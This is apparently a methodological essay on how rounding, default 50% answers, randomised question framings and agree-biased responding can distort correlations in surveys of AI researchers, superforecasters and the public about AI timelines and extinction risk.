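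*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended logarithmic scoring for this reason, along with practice at probabilities below 1%. It warned that people tend to ignore a very unlikely event until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight. After the tournament, Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, described plans to test whether top forecasters can judge such probabilities consistently, and whether they can judge them accurately in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. A commenter suggested having people first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then narrow it down. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not yet tried the reference events on superforecasters or experts.

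Even if experts do move less, that could make correlations worse in a survey that mixes them with other people. If superforecasters dropped by three powers of ten and experts by four, as the reader guessed, that difference alone would produce a correlation of 0.2 between two unrelated beliefs with a standard deviation of 1 in a sample with equal numbers of each group.

### Does "5%" mean a much smaller number?

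The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Perhaps many of them had a far smaller probability in mind and wrote 5% because the question made them think of whole numbers between 0 and 100. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem. Its *FAQ* points out that somebody who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%.

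That answer works if the problem is rounding, but people may also use "5%" almost as a word, meaning something like "unlikely, but worth worrying about". Karger recalls Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, saying on a podcast that she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction. Asked whether that meant zero, she replied, in his paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." The college graduates likewise gave medians of 2% and 5%, not 0% or 1%, before switching to one in many millions.

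The rest of the distribution is a better defence of the 5% answers. Many of the AI researchers gave much higher numbers, and someone who answered 50% is very unlikely to have meant one in a million. If only the answers near 5% stood for tiny probabilities, the true distribution would have many people above 10% and hardly anyone around 5%, which would be strange.

AI Impacts also argues that if seeing a few rare events for comparison led people to lower their estimates, those who had thought more about the subject should already have lower ones. Yet respondents who had given a lot of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the others. This is weak evidence, because worrying about AI is a reason to think about it, and people can think about AI for years without comparing its risk with that of rare events such as lightning strikes.

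The drop also doesn't show that the lower numbers are more accurate. AI Impacts knew of only one study that had found the effect, and some of that study's results are hard to believe. In the second survey, the public's median for extinction from all causes was 1 in 15 million, about 600 times lower than the 1 in 25,000 that both superforecasters and experts gave for non-human causes alone. Unless the forecasters greatly overestimated the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, the public's answers were far too low.

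AI Impacts concedes that many of the 0% and 1% answers might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but says that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. It could make a large difference to correlations on a logarithmic scale. If one respondent writes 1% for each of three dangers but means one in a million, and another writes 1% for each and means it, their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, but the survey records identical answers.

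## Round numbers and the answer "50 percent"

People round when they write 1% for a risk of one in a million, or 30% for "somewhere between a quarter and a third". Such rounding mostly adds noise to correlations. But some people write 50% because they have no idea, and doing this on several questions can make unrelated answers look strongly linked. These answers also complicate the defence of the AI researchers' 5% median. That defence relied partly on colleagues' much higher answers, and some who wrote 50% may not have meant it as an estimate.

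The best evidence on both habits comes from outside AI. The Health and Retirement Study (HRS), a large survey of older Americans run every two years since 1992, asks each person for many probabilities, such as the chance that they will live to 75, that they will lose their job within a year, or that the United States will fall into an economic depression within ten years.

### Rounding as a personal habit

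HRS respondents can answer with any whole number from 0 to 100, but most choose multiples of five or ten. The instructions may encourage this, since the interviewer illustrates the scale with a 10 percent and an 80 percent chance of rain.

One round answer is little evidence of how a person rounds, so Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari looked at all of a person's answers in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010). They read a 50 as anything from 25% to 75% if the person only ever answers 0, 50 or 100. They read a 30 as 25% to 35% if the person also uses other multiples of ten but nothing finer, and as 27.5% to 32.5% if the person has answered 15 or 35 somewhere.

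Their study used the 2006 wave of the survey. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) extended the analysis to the seven waves from 2002 to 2014. The table sorts respondents by the least rounded answer they gave in a wave.

| Finest answer given | Share of respondents, lowest to highest wave |
|---|---|
| No answer to any question | 0.9–2.5% |
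| Only 0 and 100 | 1.9–2.9% |
| Only 0, 50 and 100 | 1.9–3.9% |
| Other multiples of 10 | 26–34% |
| Other multiples of 5 | 43–51% |
| At least one answer of 1–4 or 96–99 | 10–14% |
| Some other number, such as 37 | 2–4% |

These shares depend on how many questions people answer. Ying (2017) reproduced the 2006 results in a thesis, then classified the same people using random sets of 12 questions instead of all 38. The share of men in the "multiples of 5" category fell from 53% to 37%, because they had fewer chances to give a finer answer. This method could not identify anyone's rounding habit from a survey with two or three questions about AI risk.

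People's rounding habits persist over time, though perhaps less than they first appear to. Between 2002 and 2014, 39% of respondents stayed in the same rounding category and another 39% moved to a neighbouring one, which Giustinelli and colleagues consider remarkable stability. But most people fall into the two largest categories, which are neighbours. If the 2014 categories had been shuffled randomly among respondents, about 29% would have matched their 2002 category, compared with the 39% observed, and about 69% would have landed in the same or a neighbouring one, compared with 78%. The habits are probably steadier than this comparison suggests, since a single answer of 35 is enough to move a person from the tens category to the fives.

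Giustinelli and colleagues also found that 40% to 61% of people, depending on the topic, rounded more finely near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Only 3% to 7% did the opposite. For example, someone who answers 5, 30, 60 and 85 to four questions about money seems to round to the nearest five at the ends and the nearest ten in between. This is mildly reassuring for AI risk surveys, where many answers are near the bottom of the scale.

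### What rounding does to a correlation

Rounding to the nearest ten moves an answer by up to five points in either direction. If these errors are unrelated across two questions, they act as noise. For beliefs with a standard deviation of *S* points, spread smoothly over several rounding steps of size *h*, the approximate result is:

*observed r = true correlation × S² / (S² + h²/12)*

Rounding to the nearest ten lowers a correlation of 0.5 to 0.46 when beliefs have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only to 0.49 when the standard deviation is 25 points. Rounding to the nearest five has a smaller effect.

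Differences in rounding habits can create a little correlation between answers when many people hold similar beliefs. Suppose three people all think that each of two dangers has a 3% chance of occurring. One rounds to the nearest ten and writes 0% twice, another rounds to the nearest five and writes 5% twice, and the third writes 3% twice. Their answers about the two dangers correlate perfectly, even though their beliefs are identical. But these rounding differences have a standard deviation of only about 2 points, so in a population whose beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of this size would add less than 0.01 to the correlation. The effect could matter more if the answers are converted to log-odds.

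Rounding can discard real information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match the precision of common verbal expressions of likelihood, including some recommended to intelligence analysts. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

Ordinary rounding affects accuracy scores much less than defaulting to 50%. On the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, rounding correct probabilities to the nearest 10% worsens the score by only about 0.002 per question on average. Answering 50% when the correct probability is 10% worsens it by an average of 0.32. Scoring therefore gives forecasters a strong reason not to default to 50% but almost no reason to stop rounding. *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters* (Clements, 2021) found clear evidence of rounding in the probabilities that US economic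 forecasters gave for a decline, but only modest rounding in their forecasts of inflation and unemployment.

### Fifty as "no idea"

In the 1990s, several surveys of unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, found a surplus of answers at exactly 50%. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) ran two studies to find out why. They found that the surplus appeared when people had to supply a number themselves and disappeared when the scale listed explicit options, and concluded that some people use 50% to mean "fifty–fifty", an everyday way of saying that they have no idea.

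The HRS has a similar surplus of 50s. Its closest question to a forecast of catastrophe is probably the one about the chance of an economic depression within ten years. On that question, 23% of responses were exactly 50, while 30, 40, 60 and 70 together made up 17%. In later waves, when people gave 50 as their own chance of survival, interviewers asked whether they thought living and dying were about equally likely or were "just unsure" about the chances. *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2012) reports that about two-thirds chose "just unsure".

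But people can be unsure and still have a belief. Someone who thinks the chance is between 30% and 60% may well say 50 and call themselves unsure. In another survey, Manski and Molinari asked people what range of probabilities they had in mind. Hudomiet and Willis report that about half said their answer was exact, and the others gave ranges averaging 18 points wide. People who had answered 50 did not give clearly wider ranges than those who had given other round answers.

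Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, separated the two explanations statistically. Someone who rounds to the nearest 50 should often say 0 or 100 as well, so a large number of 50s without many 0s and 100s points to a default. They modelled four HRS questions and estimated how many people gave a 50 that had nothing to do with their actual belief:

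| Question | All answers of 50 | Estimated defaults to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Health will limit work within ten years | 32% | 22% |
| Working full time after 62 | 15% | 5% |
| Receiving an inheritance within ten years | 4% | 0.5% |
| Leaving at least $10,000 | 7% | 0.05% |

Rounding therefore explains most of the 50s on three of the four questions. Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, also attributes most 50s to coarse rounding. Defaulting to 50 seems to depend heavily on the question. It was common only on the question about future health problems, which people may find harder to judge than their family's money.

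For AI risk, which explanation is right matters a lot, because a 50 from rounding still means the person puts the risk at 25% or more, whereas a default 50 could come from someone who would say 3% after some thought. It is unclear which of the four questions AI extinction most resembles. It is hard to judge, like future health, but AI researchers are unusually well educated, and on the health question college graduates were about 8 percentage points less likely to give 50 as a default than otherwise similar people who had only finished high school.

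### How a default creates a correlation

Suppose 20% of respondents answer 50 to two questions because they have no idea. The other 80% answer the two questions independently, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The first group's answers are 40 points above the second group's mean on both questions, so the covariance between the two answers is 0.2 × 0.8 × 40² = 256. The variance of each answer is 0.8 × 10² + 256 = 336. The correlation is therefore 256/336, or about 0.76, but it would be zero without the first group.

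A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the answers, is less sensitive to how far the defaulters' answers are from everyone else's. It is about 0.48 if nobody else answers 50 or more, which is still substantial for two questions whose answers reflect no shared belief.

If *d* is the share of defaulters, *G* the gap between 50 and the average of the other answers, and *S* the standard deviation of those other answers, the general result is:

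*r = dG² / (S² + dG²)*

The table keeps the mean of the other answers at 10%:

| Share answering 50 to both | *r* if the others' standard deviation is 10 | *r* if it is 20 | Rank correlation if nobody else reaches 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

All of this assumes that the same people default on both questions. If 20% default on each question but only half of them are the same people, the first correlation falls from 0.76 to 0.29. If defaulting on one question is unrelated to defaulting on the other, the correlation falls to zero.

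The HRS gives only partial evidence on this point. People who defaulted on a question in one wave tended to do so again in later waves, and they were more likely to refuse to answer it or to say "don't know". But Kleinjans and van Soest analysed each question separately, so their results don't show whether a person who defaults on health also defaults on work. They cite an earlier study by Bassett and Lumsdaine, which found that a person's answers to different probability questions shared a component unrelated to any particular question. A default could produce this component, but so could general optimism or pessimism.

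People who answer 50 to everything are rare in the HRS. In any wave, at most 4% of respondents used only 0, 50 and 100, with at least one 50. Assuming that 20% of people default on every question in a long survey would therefore be a mistake. Consistent defaults are more plausible on two neighbouring questions about the same unfamiliar subject, and the table shows that even 5% of respondents defaulting could matter if the other answers lie close together.

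The direction of the effect depends on how the other respondents answer. Suppose the second question asks about the chance that AI will match human workers by 2100, and the others give a mean of 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 20% who answer 50 to both questions are now 40 points above the others' mean on extinction and 30 points below it on AI progress, which produces a correlation of −0.70. They would look like people who fear AI but doubt it will become very capable. If the others' mean on the second question were 50%, defaulting to 50 would create no correlation.

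### The Harvard poll and other AI forecasts

The Harvard audience poll in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how difficult it can be to detect default answers in published results. Before the event, the median answer of the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40–60% bin, which was labeled "roughly a coin flip". There were seven bins, and only the middle three were 20 points wide. Listing explicit options removed the surplus of 50s in Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin's studies, but a label like this may bring it back, because it means the same thing as "fifty–fifty".

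Kestin and Soares don't report how many people chose each bin, but their summary figures narrow the possibilities. Before the event, 51 of the 89 audience members (57%) put the risk at 40% or higher. The median fell in the "roughly a coin flip" bin, so at most 44 of those 51 can have chosen a higher bin, and at least 7 must have chosen the coin-flip bin. Given the mean of 50.5%, calculated from the bin midpoints, at most 34 can have chosen it. The bin therefore held between 8% and 38% of the audience, which could be a few people with moderate views or a large group of people who chose it by default.

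Only 17% of the audience were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimates before the event, and 28% were afterwards. People whose risk estimates rose also tended to gain confidence, with a correlation of 0.29 between the two changes. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people genuinely updated their beliefs. The correlation would also fit people who chose the 50 percent bin because they had no opinion, then formed one during the event. Breaking down confidence by bin could help distinguish these explanations, because people without an opinion should mostly describe their answers as guesses.

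The poll collected only one probability from each respondent, so even the counts for each bin could not show whether defaulting to 50% makes forecasts of different dangers correlate. The poll also put people who would have written 41%, 50% or 59% in the same bin.

When a survey collects exact numbers, the share of answers at 5%, 10% and 50% shows how coarsely people round. A sharp peak at 50%, with few answers at 40% or 60%, would suggest coarse rounding or a default answer. To estimate the effect on a correlation, an analyst also needs to know how many people answered 50% to both questions. A follow-up question would help to identify people who meant 50%. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people who had judged their chances of living or dying in the next ten years whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. Deleting every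 50% would be too crude, because some people do think AI is as likely as not to cause a catastrophe.

The mean is easier to correct than the correlation. If one AI researcher in ten wrote 50% to mean "no idea", those answers would account for 5 points of the group's 16.2% mean. Removing them would shift the median only slightly, and much less than the mean.

Few participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can have defaulted to 50%, since fewer than about one in twenty put extinction from AI or from nuclear war that high. But a few 50s could still largely determine the correlation between two sets of percentages. If one person in a hundred answers 50% to both questions, and everyone else's answers are independent with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation is about 0.86, while the rank correlation is about 0.03.

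## The Expert Survey on Progress in AI: one question framing per respondent

In its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different framings of a question, so a large difference between the groups must come from the framing. But each respondent gets the same framing for all questions about dates. When an analyst pools the groups, this alone makes a respondent's answers to those questions correlate. The Forecasting Research Institute did not randomly assign framings to its college graduates.

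### Two ways to ask for a date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, 15% of those contacted. All had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The forecasts date from October 2023 and are useful here only as a record of how people respond to questions.

One of the main questions asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents saw a "fixed-years" version and gave the probability that this would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half saw a "fixed-probabilities" version and gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. (The other date questions used 50 years instead of 40. The 40 began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the researchers kept it so that the results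 would stay comparable.)

To minimise confusion, each respondent saw only one framing across all questions about dates. According to AI Impacts, the survey's random assignments were independent apart from this and some open-ended follow-up questions.

Grace and her colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% chance 34 years after the survey for the fixed-years half and 17 years after it for the fixed-probabilities half. The raw answers also differ by a factor of two. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the data, reports that the median person in the fixed-probabilities half gave 20 years for a 50% chance, while the median person in the fixed-years half gave a 50% chance within 40 years. The fixed-years framing had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022,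 but nobody knows which framing is more accurate.

### What pooling the halves does to a correlation

Pooling the halves has the same effect as pooling the experts and superforecasters in the tournament. For example, people in the fixed-years half will tend to give later dates for both AI that can replace truck drivers and AI that can replace surgeons, even if researchers' beliefs about the two milestones are unrelated.

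A few people give very late dates, so it makes sense to take the natural logarithm of the number of years. On that scale, a twofold gap is always 0.69. If the two halves are equal in size, the gap adds a quarter of its square, 0.69²/4 = 0.12, to the covariance of the two answers and to the variance of each. If the answers within each half have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.12/1.12, or about 0.11.

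That standard deviation is realistic. For the fixed-probabilities half, Adamczewski gives 7, 20 and 50 years as the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of the even-odds date for all tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95.

If *g* is the gap between the halves in logs and *S* the standard deviation within each half, the general result is:

*pooled r = (S² × r within the halves + g²/4) / (S² + g²/4)*

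With *S* at 1, this gives:

| Correlation within each half | Pooled, twofold gap | Pooled, threefold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

For some milestones the gap is wider than twofold. For retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years half gave a 50% chance by 2043, while 85% of the fixed-probabilities half expected a 50% chance by 2043 or earlier. The halves were therefore about one standard deviation apart. If two otherwise unrelated questions both had gaps of this size, their answers would correlate at about 0.2 when the halves are pooled.

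Computing the correlation separately in each half and averaging the results completely removes the effect of the framing gap. Anyone can do this, because Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised data. It does not remove response habits that vary from person to person within a half, although comparing the halves could help expose some of them.

For some pairs of questions, too few people answered both for this to work. Each person answered questions about only four of 39 tasks, and each task received around 250 estimates. If the assignment was fully random, about 20 people gave dates for any pair of tasks, or 10 in each half. The questions about occupations are more useful, since 774 people answered the whole set.

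By contrast, pooling lowers the correlation between dates and extinction risk. Everyone answered the extinction questions with a percentage, while the framing of the date questions was randomly assigned, so the gap between the halves adds variation to the dates that is unrelated to the risk answers. If early dates and high risk correlate at 0.30 within each half, the pooled figure will be about 0.28. An analyst who ignored the framing would therefore find people's dates slightly more correlated with one another, and slightly less correlated with their risk estimates, than they really are.

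How the analyst codes answers of "never" could matter far more. Some people wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, and Grace and colleagues recorded these answers as 100,000,000 years. They found that the exact figure made no difference to their analysis, but it could change a correlation greatly. Suppose one person in a hundred answers "never" to both of two questions, and everyone else gives unrelated answers centred on 50 years, with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logs. The correlation between the logged answers is about 0.68 if the analyst records "never" as 100,000,000 years, and 0.08 if the analyst records it as 1,000 years.

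That proportion is about right for the question on automating all occupations. The mean answer for a 50% chance was 784,000 years, which suggests that slightly under 1% of the fixed-probabilities half said "never". These people may well have a consistent view of AI, but the strength of the correlation would depend on the arbitrary number used to code "never", unless it were a rank correlation.

### Tasks and occupations

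The survey also asked some respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, again meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116 for all occupations, compared with 2047 for all tasks.

An occupation seems to be little more than a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Yet the forecasts for occupations were more than sixty years later in 2016, 2022 and 2023 alike. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they offer several possible explanations:

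- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before giving a date for all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation that they expected to be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have changed their general expectations.
- People may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks.
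- Some may have answered the question about occupations as if it asked when employers would adopt the technology, although the wording ruled this out.

The first two are differences in how the survey presented the questions, while the others are about how respondents interpreted them. If respondents understood "tasks" and "occupations" as different things, the gap is not a framing effect.

Adamczewski prefers to treat the task and occupation questions as two framings of one question and combines the answers with equal weight. That is defensible for a headline forecast and stops readers from choosing whichever date they like, but it is a poor idea for correlations. In the half of the sample given fixed probabilities, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. Merging answers that far apart into a single measure of timelines would weaken a correlation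 of 0.30 with extinction risk to roughly 0.25.

The questions about occupations are also logically linked. Someone who expects surgeons not to be automated for 60 years cannot consistently expect all occupations to be automated in 30. A high correlation between those two dates would therefore be weak evidence of a general outlook on AI, even after an analyst has accounted for the framing.

### The extinction question in four versions

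The answers about catastrophe changed much less than the dates when the wording changed. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. Everyone also saw a question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. It asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The results for 2023 were:

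| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

AI Impacts takes the similar medians as evidence that the typical researcher's answer does not depend on the exact wording. That seems right for these four versions, but all of them asked for percentages, so the comparison can't show whether people who wrote "5%" had a much smaller number in mind. The survey also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and in 2023 half of the respondents saw an additional example about bias in AI systems, which made no detectable difference to the answers.

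But respondents also gave a higher median and mean probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more likely. The difference in means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it, and the medians in 2022 were also 10% and 5%. Naming loss of control may have made a disaster easier to imagine. Some respondents may instead have read the question as asking what would happen if humans were unable to control AI.

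The effect is larger in the means. The average answer was about 16.6% across the three extinction questions, compared with 9% for an extremely bad outcome. Respondents to the outcome question had to assume that the machines would exist, which should have raised their answers. "Extremely bad" also seems to cover at least as much as extinction or disempowerment. The mean for the outcome question was probably lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

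So the median hardly changed, but the high answers, which most affect correlations between percentages, fell considerably. A correlation might not hold under the same change of wording.

Requiring the answers to add up to 100% also creates negative correlations between them, because a researcher who gives more to an extremely bad outcome must give less to the others. If five answers have a fixed total and all vary equally, the average correlation between them is exactly −0.25, whatever people believe. Despite this, Grace and colleagues found that many people who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones. Those people may think that AI will be very powerful and could turn out well or badly. Some may also have had no idea and written 20% for each of the five outcomes, much as others write 50% when a question has two possible outcomes.

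Pooling the three extinction questions does little harm by comparison. Their means differ by at most 5 points, while the answers to each have a standard deviation of more than 20 points. The questions were also randomly assigned, independently of the framing for dates, so pooling them can't create a correlation between dates and risk.

### Dietterich's objection

Changing a few words within a questionnaire can't show whether the whole questionnaire pushes people in one direction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks this one does, and he declined to take the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already see AI as an existential threat. He objects in particular to questions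 that required respondents to assume that machines will someday be able to outperform people at every task. Not every AI researcher accepts that assumption, and he thinks almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

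Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question, though not to the exclusion of everything else. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction in the survey.

Grace's reply justifies asking the question but does not show that the framing had no effect. The results only weakly support van Erven's complaint as an explanation for high answers, because answers were higher for the version that named a cause, however vaguely. Testing Dietterich's broader claim would require a control group given a questionnaire written from a different perspective on AI.

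If he is right, the main damage is to the averages, unless the questionnaire swayed some people more than others.

Asking respondents to assume that powerful AI will exist could hide a real correlation between expecting it and fearing it. Suppose two researchers each see a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if powerful AI exists, but one is sure that it will exist and the other puts the chance at 20%. If nothing else could cause the outcome, their overall estimates of the risk are 10% and 2%. If the question told them to assume that powerful AI will exist, both would answer 10%. The three extinction questions did not include this instruction, so they are better suited to measuring the correlation.

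Refusals like Dietterich's could also affect correlations. If researchers who expect AI to arrive late and consider it safe decline the survey, the remaining answers cover a narrower range, which usually weakens correlations. AI Impacts believes that few people decline because of their opinions, but its direct evidence is a tiny informal poll.

Grace also led a survey in 2024. AlexChalk asked for more recent figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. AI Impacts does not appear to have published them.

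### Three scenarios for 2030

A dispute in 2025 raised similar problems in a newer project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks computer scientists, economists, other experts and the general public about AI. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, write respectable short stories, and run household robots that load some dishwashers. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. On average, experts said 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

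Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario involved a great deal of progress and that the survey offered no option for less. Panelists might take the slow scenario as a hint about the least progress they should expect.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, answered that anyone expecting less could still choose "slow" as the best match. He added that other questions in the survey allowed very low answers, and that panelists gave the slow scenario only 28%, which suggests that most did not find it wildly ambitious. Bouchard replied that no one can tell from the answers to a single version whether its wording influenced them, since a defender could explain away a high figure as easily as a low one.

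Bouchard is right, because we would expect a figure of 28% whether the panelists were already optimistic or the scenarios had made them so. Tereick's comparison with other questions is a better argument, but someone would have to carry it out. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, largely defended the question and said the institute was running its own framing tests within the panel.

Because the question has no option below the slow scenario, someone who expects AI to stagnate and someone who expects exactly the slow scenario may give identical answers. This hides differences among the respondents who expect the least progress, and will tend to weaken any correlation between expected progress and risk.

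Differences in how people read the scenarios could have the opposite effect. Murphy said that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario, while Bouchard considered that scenario close to AGI. This is partly a disagreement about current AI, but it may also be about what the descriptions mean. One person may count a novel as written if the text exists, and another only if it is worth reading. Anyone who applies a loose standard to every description of AI will seem to expect rapid progress on all of them.

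A second criticism was that the institute had misreported what the percentages meant. It originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario. Bouchard pointed out that two panelists who expect 30% of the panel to choose a scenario should both answer 30%, even if one is 51% sure and the other is 99% sure. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. David Mathers, a forecaster on the panel, admitted that he had also misdescribed the question while defending the results.

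If panelists answered different questions, their answers could correlate for that reason alone. Suppose two questions in this format concern unrelated outcomes that most people think unlikely. On each question, half of the panel give their own probability, which averages 25%. The other half give the share of votes they consider most likely, which averages 10% because they expect nearly everyone to agree in the end that the outcome did not happen. If the answers to each question have a standard deviation of 15 points within each group, the difference between the groups produces a correlation of 0.2.

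These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the same one that links dates in AI Impacts' survey. An analyst can separate the halves of that survey because the data include the framing each person saw, whereas nobody recorded how each panelist understood the scenario question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a later wave of the panel, which asked for timelines to AGI and to a "rapid" scenario. Comparing a panelist's timelines with their earlier prediction of the vote might reveal some of the misreadings, such as when someone gave rapid progress by 2030 a 0% vote but also gives it a substantial chance of arriving by then.

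## A survey of AI experts built on agree–disagree statements

Acquiescence, or agreeing regardless of content, matters most when a survey asks people to agree or disagree with statements. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how strongly they agreed with nine statements and concluded that they hold two distinct worldviews: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The key statements for each worldview are all worded so that agreement supports it, so people who agree with everything would help to create both clusters.

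### Nine statements and two clusters

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. He drew the statements from the most common objections and counterarguments in 42 interviews with AI researchers. Respondents rated the statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

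| Statement | Agree | Mean | Safety researchers' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement suggests less worry** | | | | |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.98 | 1.86 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.57 |
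| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.17 | 2.14 | 1.86 |
| **Agreement suggests more worry** | | | | |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.71 |
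| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients, whose welfare we should care about | 57% | 3.34 | 4.29 | 3.21 |

The last two statements fit their group loosely. A person can think that current methods will lead to AGI without fearing it, and the statement about moral patients concerns harm to AIs rather than harm caused by them.

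Field then drew a network that linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 in either direction and its *p*-value was below 0.05. The *p*-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the answers were unrelated. The "tool" cluster contains the statements that AIs will lack goals, that the risks are overstated and that we can turn AIs off. The "agent" cluster contains the statements about self-preservation and researchers' concern.

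These clusters group statements, not people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless cites the survey as identifying "two polarized camps" of experts, one that thinks doom is unlikely and one that thinks it is likely. Field's results don't show two such camps. The answers to a statement would have a standard deviation of 2 points if half of the respondents strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed, and 1.4 if respondents were spread evenly across the five options. The actual standard deviations range from 1.03 to 1.32, so many respondents must have answered somewhere in the middle. A population spread smoothly between the two views could easily produce the same network.

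### What agreeing with everything would do

Suppose beliefs alone would make like-worded statements correlate at +0.4 and opposed statements at −0.4, and that acquiescence accounts for 15% of the variation in every answer. People who habitually agree give high answers to both statements in any pair, even if the statements contradict each other, so acquiescence adds 0.15 to every correlation. The like-worded pairs then correlate at +0.55 and the opposed pairs at −0.25.

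This lopsidedness lets an analyst detect acquiescence. The average of the two magnitudes, 0.55 and 0.25, is the 0.4 that comes from belief, and half their difference is the 0.15 that comes from acquiescence. If all the statements pointed the same way, the analyst would see only the 0.55 and could not separate belief from acquiescence.

Field's rule for drawing lines would turn this lopsidedness into a visible pattern:

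| Correlation from belief | Like-worded pairs | Opposed pairs | Lines in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.15 | +0.15 | None |
| ±0.2 | +0.35 | −0.05 | Like-worded pairs only |
| ±0.4 | +0.55 | −0.25 | Both, the opposed pairs only just |

In the middle row, the network would show two clusters with no lines between them, even though each is the opposite of the other. The first row is more reassuring, because acquiescence of this strength could not produce any lines by itself.

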